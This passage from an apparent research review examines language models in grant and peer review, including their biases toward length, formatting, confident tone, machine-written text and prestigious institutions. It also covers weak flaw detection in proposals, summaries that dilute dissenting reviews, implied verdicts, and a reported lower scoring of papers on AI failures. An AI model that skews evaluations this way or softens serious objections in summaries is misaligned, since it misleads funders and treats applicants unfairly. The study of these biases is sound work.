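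Shared errors among reviewers matter more. If most reviewers undervalue the same kind of work, their shared judgement partly reflects that mistake rather than merit. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites studies in which novel proposals, and applicants with a record of novel work, received lower ratings. Times Higher Education reported an experiment with 150 proposals in which evaluators ranked proposals in their own specialism about 30 places lower, and ranked highly novel ideas lower by a similar amount. If a quarter of the variation in the shared judgement came from such errors, and the model had picked them up in the same proportion, cutting the lowest fifth would lose 7% of the proposals that are truly in the best tenth, instead of 5%.

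The model may also make its own errors, always against the same kind of proposal. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe a study by Machado of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Humans were more likely to fund proposals that reviewers rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not more likely to pick them when it compared proposals in pairs. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that models' final verdicts on machine-learning ideas drift towards medium novelty even when their reasoning resembles that of human judges. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that models rating research hypotheses often gave nearly identical, middling scores and agreed with experts little better than chance.

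Such a bias could do serious damage that a funder would miss if it checked only its overall recall. Suppose that a tenth of proposals are unusual and that the model scores each of them half a standard deviation lower than an ordinary proposal of equal quality (for Gemma, only about 0.15 points on the six-point scale). Cutting the lowest fifth would then lose 13% of the best unusual proposals and 5% of the best ordinary ones, but the overall loss would stay below 6%. The penalty would also fall on the same people in every round, and at every funder that used the same model.

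Using several models might not help, because in the Swedish test the models agreed with each other (0.34) more than with the experts (0.22). Sandström and Thelwall put the best model's correlation with the experts, 0.33, at 56% of the correlation between reviewers, which must then be about 0.59. Under the same assumptions, a typical model's ρ was 0.22 / √0.59, or about 0.29, and two models with unrelated errors would correlate at only 0.29², or 0.08. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from something other than the experts' shared judgement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on other tasks that errors overlap most between models from the same developer and between the most accurate models.

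The estimated loss would fall if a stronger model agreed more with reviewers. If its correlation with a single reviewer reached 0.24, it would be as good as one reviewer, and cutting the fifth of proposals it scored lowest would lose about 3% of the top tenth. It would need a correlation of 0.34 to match the mean of three reviewers.

The inputs to this calculation can also get worse. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals for EU postdoctoral fellowships now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The change coincided with the spread of language models. If reviewers' scores bunch together like this, they separate proposals less well. The calculation also doesn't account for applicants writing to please the model, which would lower the model's ρ.

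### Compared with a lottery

Some funders already accept that reviews cannot separate proposals of similar quality, so they use partial lotteries, in which experts score the proposals and chance then decides among some of them. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025), New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013, and the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation have since followed. Most of these funders reject everything below a quality threshold and draw lots among the rest.

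The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal and holds a lottery only among those whose range includes the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) explains that the foundation started with narrow ranges (50% credible intervals) to keep the lottery small, because lotteries are controversial.

In these lotteries, unlike in model triage, experts have read every proposal that enters the draw. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace the draw. Under the same assumptions, suppose three reviewers have scored every proposal and the funder must fund half of those ranked below the top 10% but within the top 30%. Proposals picked by lottery average 0.60 standard deviations above the mean in shared judgement. Those picked by the reviewers' ranking average 0.73, and those picked by the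 model's ranking average 0.77.

The model does slightly better than the reviewers' ranking here because the reviewers' averages hardly differ within this narrow band, while the model's score is a new assessment. A new human reviewer would do better than the model. Modest shared errors or gaming could erase the model's advantage over the existing reviewers.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder knows exactly how scores relate to quality, as this comparison assumes, some fixed rule always does at least as well as a lottery. The case for lotteries therefore depends on factors the comparison leaves out. Funders do not know the size or direction of their reviewers' errors, and a lottery gives unusual proposals in the draw the same chance as the others. The British Academy, which chooses at random among all small-grant applications that meet its quality threshold, cites the lighter load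 on assessors and fairness to under-represented groups and institutions.

Lotteries can also be arbitrary at the cutoff, because a small change in score can move a proposal into or out of the draw. Using real review data, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that a one-point change in a single review can alter an applicant's chance of funding by more than 0.3 under existing designs. They propose making the chance of funding rise steadily with the score instead. A model's cut has the same problem, and a funder could reduce it in the same way by sending some low-ranked proposals to reviewers at random, with better odds for those nearer the cutoff.

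Lotteries can also reduce the effort that applicants put into competing. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) shows mathematically that a lottery open to the best 45% of proposals is as efficient as a contest that funds 45%, however few grants the lottery awards. With model triage, applicants still compete for the final places, so it saves reviewers' time without reducing applicants' effort in the same way.

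## Experiments on length, style and machine authorship

The estimates of how many good proposals a cut would lose treated most of the model's error as random, and a funder can reduce random error by averaging several runs. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had six models review the same ten papers ten times each. For four of the models, the scores for a single paper had a standard deviation of about half a point on a ten-point scale, which averaging ten runs would reduce to about 0.16. But averaging would not remove a bias, such as an extra half point for every paper that sounds sure of itself, however many runs the funder used.

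A small bias does more damage when scores are tightly bunched, as Gemma 3 27B's were in the UK test. Suppose a proposal sits at the 20th percentile, on the edge of a cut, and its style adds an undeserved 0.3 points to its score. That would lift it to about the 56th percentile in the model's ranking, but only to the 32nd in a human reviewer's.

Applicants can also learn to exploit a consistent bias, but not random error. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that human reviewers' errors differ from person to person, so they partly cancel, and a trick that works on one reviewer may fail on the next. Models share more of their errors, as the Swedish test suggested. In Baumann and colleagues' data, scores from different model reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers share some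 biases too, so the difference is one of degree.

### Length

Most of the evidence on length comes from journal articles. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published between 2003 and 2023. The model scored them on the scale of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. After the researchers adjusted for publication year and the first author's country, longer titles and abstracts were associated with higher scores in all 26 fields, and the association was statistically significant in 23.

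Thelwall and Kurt think differences in quality explain most of the link between longer abstracts and higher scores. Better journals often allow longer abstracts, and some of the shortest ones belonged to case reports or to summaries for a local readership. When they compared articles within the same journal, in the five fields where the link was strongest, the correlation between length and score was only 0.11 to 0.25.

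Thelwall and Kurt also found that newer articles scored higher in every field. This would do little harm in a funding round, where all the proposals arrive together. Differences between fields are a bigger problem. Articles in biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics scored highest and those in veterinary science lowest, so a funder that ranked several disciplines in one list could reject far more proposals from some than from others. Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year. The effect of country was less clear. Articles with Canadian first authors scored above average in every field and India was the main exception among the large publishing countries, but English-speaking countries had no consistent advantage. Thelwall and Kurt could not determine whether such differences come from bias or from the research itself.

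*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) looked for bias by comparing how length and style relate to ChatGPT's scores and to expert scores, using 99,277 articles submitted to the REF. In many fields, length and complex language were more closely linked to ChatGPT's scores than to expert scores. In clinical medicine, for example, words per sentence had a correlation of 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with expert scores for the same 500 articles. However, the expert scores in that sample were Thelwall's own estimates. For the full set, the researchers had only the average score of each university department, which weakens any correlation with expert scores. *MMReview* (2025) similarly found that models gave longer full papers higher scores, out of line with human reviewers.

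The available experiments that vary length while keeping content the same use chatbot answers rather than proposals or papers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, but with 50 pairs neither figure is clearly different from zero. When Soumik made the shorter answer incomplete by cutting it off, all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content even though some of them also rewarded padding.

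*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 model judges, including GPT-4o-mini. It measured the bias differently, on a single set of chatbot questions, and warns against applying the result elsewhere. The conflict between the two studies shows mainly that length bias depends on the model and the test.

No published experiment appears to have had models score research proposals with and without padding. Length probably matters less for proposals than for abstracts, because most funders set page or word limits and applicants already write up to them. Formatting may matter more. When Soumik gave five models the same content as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of them strongly favoured the formatted version, with bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four models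 chose it 73 to 97% of the time. A funder can remove most of this effect by converting every proposal to plain text before the models score it.

### Confident and fluent writing

The best experiment on tone used papers rather than proposals. Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 504 papers, half of them accepted, from the submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, with instructions to keep the claims, evidence and length the same. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

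| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Mean score, confident | Mean score, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the best model in the UK test, the half-point gap would be about 0.28 points on the UK's six-point scale, or nearly one standard deviation of the scores it gave UK proposals. Scores would differ less between real applicants, because the cautious versions hedged about nine times as often as the original papers. But even a third of that effect would move many proposals across a cutoff.

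Most of the gap came from lower scores for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a follow-up with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three, but adding emphatic words to the cautious versions did not reliably raise scores. Applicants may therefore lose more by being open about uncertainty than they would gain by boasting.

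Both versions of these papers contained the same evidence, so the models didn't have to rely on tone as a reader who can't check a claim might reasonably do, given that hedges usually signal weaker evidence. The effect could be stronger for proposals, because they mostly describe planned work and so offer less evidence to set against the tone, but nobody has tested this.

The gap was large enough to change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Its scores were closer to human reviewers' scores than those of any other model in the study. A funder that chose a model only by its agreement with past reviewers could therefore pick one that reacts strongly to tone.

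Macharla Vasu and colleagues found much less bias based on English proficiency. They had the same papers rewritten with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native academic writers, and none of the six models showed a significant preference. When they told three of the models to weigh linguistic style heavily, those models favoured the native versions 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native ones, which shows that the experiment could detect a preference. But the non-native versions were grammatical and publishable, so the result doesn't cover proposals with real language errors.

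Human reviewers may treat non-native writers worse than these models do. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and others that found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. They also cite a study that found the journal *Stroke* gave submissions from non-English-speaking countries lower scores and accepted fewer of them, even after adjustment for other factors. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not show human reviewers the confident and cautious papers, so there is no such comparison for tone.

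Other experiments let a model rewrite papers more freely. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT models 60 ICLR papers, each with a review written by a model, and had them rewrite the papers. Scores from model reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words but also more hedges, which suggests that something other than confident wording drove the gain. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the results didn't support, so the changes went beyond style. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial automated edits raised a paper's overall score in 36% of cases.

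*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that human-written papers scored higher the more of their text a model had polished, although the polishing preserved the reported results. It also found that three models scored papers about the limitations of AI models lower than matched papers on other subjects, and suggests that training models to give positive responses may be the cause. If the same holds for proposals, it would matter to funders of alignment research, because much of that research looks for ways AI systems fail.

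### Machine-written proposals

Only one experiment appears to have compared human-written and machine-written proposals using both human and model reviewers. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, from the University of Tokyo's Kavli IPMU and its partners, describe it in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. For each of eight research projects, an expert wrote a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc working on the topic turned this brief into a one-page proposal without AI. A student from outside the topic gave the same brief to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek with a fixed prompt and kept each model's first answer.

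The experiment used 32 proposals, 8 written by humans and 24 by models. Each had the same four headings and a method section with fewer than 300 words and at most five steps. The researchers used ChatGPT to correct spelling and grammar in the human proposals, so that mistakes would not reveal which ones humans had written. Four human reviewers, all faculty members or senior postdocs, scored the anonymous proposals from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored them in the same way. Both are much newer than the models that wrote the proposals in mid-2025.

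| Written by | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Average of the three models | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| Humans | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

Human and model reviewers gave the human-written proposals about the same score. The human reviewers scored the machine-written proposals almost the same as the human-written ones, while the model reviewers scored the machine-written ones 0.9 points higher.

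With only eight human-written proposals, the human reviewers' average score for them is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, so the near-tie could hide a moderate difference in quality. The model reviewers' preference is less likely to be due to chance, since they scored the machine-written proposals higher in all eight projects. Other weaknesses are that the human reviewers were four of the study's authors, the proposals were far shorter than real ones, and all the projects were in physics and astronomy.

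The human reviewers' preferences also varied by project. They favored the human-written proposal in five projects and the machine-written ones in three, including one where the human plan was so thin that it scored 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the quality of the human plan and the advantage of the machine-written proposals. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the advantage is the machine score minus the human score.

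Both model reviewers correctly identified whether each of the 32 proposals was written by a human or a machine, while the human reviewers were right about 79% of the machine-written and 72% of the human-written ones. Recognising machine authorship doesn't seem to explain why the models scored those proposals higher, though. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 67% of the machine-written proposals and still scored them higher than the human-written ones (4.24 against 3.72). A version of the test in which a model scored every proposal before judging its origin produced the same gap of about one point.

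The rubric more likely explains the gap. The model reviewers' gap was more than 1.1 points on clarity and on resources, but only about 0.6 to 0.75 on methods and feasibility. The machine-written proposals had uniform phases and long lists of tools, which earn points under the rubric's clarity and resources criteria. The human reviewers used the same rubric, but they often saw a tidy template as a sign of machine writing and criticised round-number timelines and irrelevant methods. The model reviewers may have applied the rubric more literally. The effect on applicants is the same whether this is a bias towards machine-written text or towards text that fits a rubric.

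The evidence on whether models favour writing from their own family is mixed. Some results show no such preference, since both model reviewers gave their highest marks to the proposals ChatGPT had written, and in the *FundingClaw* test GPT-5.5 gave its lowest marks to its own proposals. But when GPT models had rewritten the papers, Baumann and colleagues found larger gains with GPT reviewers than with Claude, which is consistent with a preference for their own family. A funder therefore couldn't rely on using a different company's model from the one its applicants use to avoid this bias.

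Suppose half the applicants write their own proposals, half use a model, and human reviewers think the two groups equally good. Suppose also that the model reviewers' scores follow bell curves with the averages, one point apart, and the spreads that Liu and colleagues found. By a rough calculation, a funder that cut the lowest-scoring fifth would reject about 39% of the human-written proposals and about 1% of the machine-written ones. Light editing by a model wouldn't protect applicants, since ChatGPT had already corrected the human-written proposals in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

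Human experts supplied all the ideas in the experiment, so it did not test the ideas themselves. Liu and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who found that expert reviewers rated models' research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, though somewhat less feasible. That study, first posted in 2024, used models that are now far behind the leading ones. If human experts also find some machine-generated ideas better, a machine-assisted proposal may deserve part of its higher score, and a test that keeps the idea fixed would miss that part.

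### Names and institutions

Experiments on identity give a model the same paper with different author details. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini assess ten *PNAS* articles under 40 invented names that signalled gender and race. They paired each name in turn with Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model acted as an editor in some prompts and as a reviewer in others.

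Papers from the less prestigious universities scored lower than those from Harvard and Stanford, by 1.0% with the model as editor and 0.6% with the model as reviewer. As reviewer, the model recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% of the Harvard and Stanford papers. Gender and race alone changed the outcomes by 0.3% or less. The recommended rejection rate for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

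These effects are small, but the articles had all passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect the prestige penalty to persist and perhaps grow with weaker submissions. Small effects also matter more when scores are bunched together. In the UK test, one per cent of Gemma's average score is about 0.05 points, which would move a proposal from the 20th to about the 25th percentile.

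Famous names had larger effects. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), which used more than 1,000 economics papers, found that GPT rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of top male economists than without names. GPT, Gemma and Llama rated papers lower under top women's names than under top men's. Every model gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard, but Claude, unlike the others, did not favour famous authors. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models also favoured senior researchers and long publication records. Even where the final ratings looked neutral, a more sensitive measure showed a preference for high-status institutions.

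Human reviewers have similar biases, at least about prestige. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for those from top-ranked institutions. The evidence on gender is mixed. Wennerås and Wold found a strong bias against women in the Swedish fellowship competition, while a later analysis of 145 journals found no systematic disadvantage for women. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o-mini was more or less biased than human reviewers, because none assessed the ten *PNAS* papers.

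No published experiment appears to have swapped names or universities on research proposals. Results from such an experiment would also be harder to interpret, because funders such as UKRI ask reviewers to judge whether the team can deliver the project, and a laboratory's record is relevant to that. A funder could have the model score only an anonymous description of the research and let human reviewers assess the team.

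An author's identity is easier to hide from a model than from people, who often recognise established researchers, but models can sometimes identify authors too. GPT-4o-mini identified who had really written six of the ten *PNAS* articles because earlier versions and press coverage had entered its training data. It stopped doing so after Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. Most proposals are confidential, but a model could still identify an applicant whose proposal builds on their own published work.

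Removing names may also leave some differences in place. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, withheld author information for 89,744 REF articles and still found a pattern in ChatGPT's scores that favoured male first authors. The pattern did not appear in solo-authored work in the social sciences, arts and humanities, and differences in the complexity of the abstracts did not explain it. Differences in field, topic or method might. If women more often work on subjects that the model scores low, hiding their names won't help them. A funder would notice this only by comparing the model's scores for men and women with its own reviewers' scores for the same proposals.

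## Critiques and summaries that models write for human reviewers

A funder that distrusts a model's scores can use the model only to write text for human reviewers. The model might list a proposal's weaknesses, comment on a reviewer's draft or summarize several reviews for the panel, while people still make the decision. This is safer only if the text is reliable or its readers notice when it isn't.

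### Flaws planted in real proposals

Experts disagree about the weaknesses of a real proposal, so it is hard to tell whether a model has found the right ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by damaging a proposal in a known way and checking whether the model detects the damage. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) used this method on six EPSRC applications by computer scientists at one university.

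The researchers designed 42 flaws in six categories. Funding flaws included inflated budgets and missing justifications for costs, and timeline flaws included schedules longer than the call allowed. Competency flaws came from removing key people or evidence of their skills. Clarity flaws came from leaving acronyms unexplained, making methods vague and deleting background. Impact flaws included irrelevant partners and missing long-term outcomes. For flaws in alignment with the call, the researchers changed the call document and left the proposal as it was.

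A small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, then reviewed the damaged proposals in three ways:

- **Single pass.** The model read the call, UKRI's guidelines and the whole proposal at once, and wrote one review.
- **Section by section.** It reviewed four groups of sections separately, covering the research plan, the team, the costs and the ethics.
- **Panel of personas.** It wrote five reviews in different roles, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. It then ranked the reviews without knowing which role had written each, and finally merged them in the role of chair.

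Three other models judged whether each review criticised the planted flaw, giving half credit for a vague mention. The table shows the share of flaws caught, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Type of flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Panel of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Competency | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Alignment with the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
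| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| All flaws | 16% | 29% | 16% |

Across all three set-ups, the model missed nearly four in five flaws. It did best on alignment, catching 70% of the cases in which the researchers had added a new cross-cutting theme to the call. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many real calls in training, so an altered one stood out. If so, the result overstates how well the model would notice a proposal that doesn't fit an ordinary call.

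The model almost never noticed clarity flaws, and it missed every unexplained acronym. Thorne and colleagues think it worked out the meaning from context instead of flagging the gap. Before designing the flaws, they consulted experienced EPSRC reviewers, who complained about this kind of gap. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found something similar with papers, where every model it tested listed writing quality as a weakness 5 to 12 percentage points less often than human reviewers did. The clarity flaws in the proposals also included vague methods, so a model that fills in gaps could fail to notice that an applicant has no worked-out method.

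Reading section by section probably worked better because the full input often exceeded 30,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and models reason less well over long documents. But this set-up also generated 5 to 19 times as much text as the single pass, which gave it more chances to mention a planted flaw. It was also harsher. Its scores averaged about 1.2 points lower than the other set-ups' scores, and 48% of its comments on two of the proposals were negative, compared with 17% of the expert reviewers' comments. The test didn't penalize false alarms, so some of the advantage may come from making more criticisms. But harshness alone would not explain why its scores were also steadier. About half the variation in its scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the panel.

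The panel used seven to eight times as many tokens as the single pass and caught no more flaws. All five personas were the same model reading the same long document, so they probably missed the same things. The chair also gave less weight to unusual comments, so a flaw that only one persona noticed could be dropped. Thorne and colleagues did not test these explanations, but simulated reviewers also did not help in Wang and colleagues' telescope study.

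Two of the proposals came with comments from four expert reviewers each, which the researchers compared with the model's. Most of the model's points did not appear in the experts' comments, and only about 2% contradicted them. Many of the model's points concerned data protection or environmental sustainability, which experienced reviewers tend to cover with a general remark that the applicant has dealt with ethics. Human annotators agreed with the model's praise more than with its criticism, so a reviewer who received such a critique would have to pick out the few serious objections from many small ones.

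Six proposals are enough to compare the set-ups, because each was tested on the same proposals and flaws. They are too few to show how often a model would miss flaws in a funder's real applications. Running each proposal many times produced more than 7,000 reviews but did not add variety to the sample of proposals. Thorne and colleagues treat their detection rates as upper limits because some of the flaws were cruder than real mistakes, but a larger model might well do better. Thorne and colleagues also didn't give the damaged proposals to human reviewers, who would have missed some of the flaws too.

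### Model reviews and advice at conferences

The largest trials in live review have involved papers, not proposals. AAAI, a leading AI conference, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

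Biswas and colleagues tested a system that examined a paper in five stages, each looking for one kind of problem, and could run code and search the web. They used 783 versions of accepted papers, each with one planted error. The system caught 64% of the errors, while a single prompt caught 43%. The stage aimed at the relevant kind of error caught 61% alone, so most of the gain came from dividing up the task, as it did with the EPSRC proposals. However, the final review sometimes left out what an earlier stage had found. The stage for errors about a paper's significance caught 53% of them, but only 45% made it into the final review.

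In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, above all for finding technical errors. Among reviewers and the more senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would struggle to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of novelty and significance.

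Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation. People may not notice when a text has influenced them, and the pilot had no control group for measuring an effect on decisions because every paper got an AI review.

ICLR did have a control group when it tested a narrower use of a model in 2024. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of the conference's roughly 45,000 reviews and had a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 send the reviewers private advice. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It read the paper and the review but not the reviewer's scores, and the reviewer could ignore the advice.

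Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received advice, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Those pairs came only from reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the advice, so they show the system at its best. Across all the reviews chosen for advice, including those that never got any, the average gain in length was only 14 words.

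The advice had little effect on the verdicts. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review chosen for advice and 30.8% for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. But by a rough calculation from the number of papers, the results are also consistent with an increase of about three percentage points.

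Model feedback on a reviewer's finished draft is the best-tested use of a model in peer review, and a funder could copy it for about 50 cents per review. Reviewers get the feedback after they have read the document and formed an opinion, so it improves their reviews but does not save them time.

### How a summary can decide a case

Summaries save time. The University of California, San Francisco runs a small grant programme for medical teaching, which receives 25 to 30 full proposals a year, each with three reviews. UCSF's *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* (2026) describes software that condenses the reviewers' comments into strengths, weaknesses, timeline and budget for the programme's leaders to edit. The software also checks submissions for requirements such as word count, and those checks matched human ones on 23 of 27 proposals (85%). That comparison did not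 assess the summaries, which the team planned to test in January 2026 by recording every correction the leaders made.

A model can in effect decide whether a proposal is funded without scoring it, through what its summary of the reviews mentions and how strongly the summary is worded. Suppose two reviewers praise a proposal and a third points out that the dataset it depends on ended in 2019. One summary might read "reviewers were enthusiastic, with one query about data", and another "one reviewer reports that the necessary data do not exist". Neither is false, but a panellist who read only the first would probably fund the proposal, and one who read only the second would probably reject it.

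Models seem prone to the first kind of summary. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that when reviewers fundamentally disagree, model-written syntheses often offer diluted compromises. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) proposes weighing conflicting reviews by their reliability, but warns that this weighting could play down a dissenting reviewer who has spotted an important flaw. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that a model summarizing reviews followed the overall ratings, especially strong rejections, and often neglected the detailed comments. This is a poor way to summarize reviews whose scores correlate at only about 0.2, because the comments may be more informative than the scores.

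Models can also misjudge which criticisms matter. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model graded criticisms of papers in Nature-family journals, with all the criticisms of a paper graded in one conversation. It repeatedly rated as significant concerns about reproducibility that experts considered marginal or unimportant, apparently because an early judgement carried over to later ones. Grading each criticism in a fresh conversation should reduce the problem.

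Models may still imply a verdict when told not to give one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) asked models to review ICLR papers without requesting an accept-or-reject decision. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

No published study appears to have measured what models leave out of summaries of research proposals. The nearest evidence comes from other documents:

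- Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews. The sentiment of the summary differed from that of the source in 22% of cases. Most of these were shifts to or from neutral, and reversals from positive to negative or back were rare. The models were small or old, and another model classified the sentiment, so some of the shifts may be classification errors.
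- Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 models' news summaries with human ones. The models' summaries often framed the story more, by selective emphasis or omission, with elevated rates for scientific and public health topics.
- *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared models' summaries of medical research with experts'. Standard quality scores showed only a small gap, but the specialists' written comments showed that the models often missed clinical relevance and depth of interpretation.
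- *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that common tests flatter models because they penalise any outside information in a summary. Human writers more often add such information deliberately, as context, while models more often make it up.

A funder that judges summaries by a short rating form could therefore miss their main weakness. The funder would learn more by planting a serious objection in one of several reviews and checking whether it appears in the summary.

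Even an accurate summary can do harm if all the reviewers read the same one. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites older research showing that uniform summaries can lead reviewers to undervalue what they alone know. Reviews at ICLR already show some loss of variety. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the criticisms in two reviews of the same paper overlapped more when both reviews were flagged as model-written than when neither was, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027.

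Suppose three reviewers read the same model-written text, and a fifth of each reviewer's error becomes common to all three as a result. With the UK figures, the correlation between any two reviewers would rise from 0.24 to 0.39, but the correlation between the average of all three and the shared judgement of independent reviewers would fall from 0.70 to 0.64. The three would do little better than two independent reviewers, whose average has a correlation of 0.62. A funder that judged the summaries by reviewer agreement would count this as an improvement.

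The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of frontier research, forbids reviewers to use AI summaries as a substitute for reading a proposal in full (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). The ban applies even when the AI runs on the reviewer's own computer, where confidentiality is not at risk, because the ERC considers understanding the whole proposal a core part of a reviewer's task. Reviewers may still use AI to polish the language of their reviews.

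### Leaning on the machine's suggestion

Anchoring happens when the first figure or opinion people see sways their later judgement. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. If either is strong, the model can determine most decisions even though a person formally makes them all.

The most relevant experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), studied a task close to grant triage. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage solutions proposed for a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the model's recommendation, and the effect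 was strongest when the recommendation was to reject.

Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone. But adding written reasons to the model's recommendation made people follow it more without improving their decisions. Persuasiveness and consistency across criteria drove the agreement, which suggests that evaluators took coherence as a sign of correctness. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the explanations led people to reject more solutions that were unconventional but had high potential.

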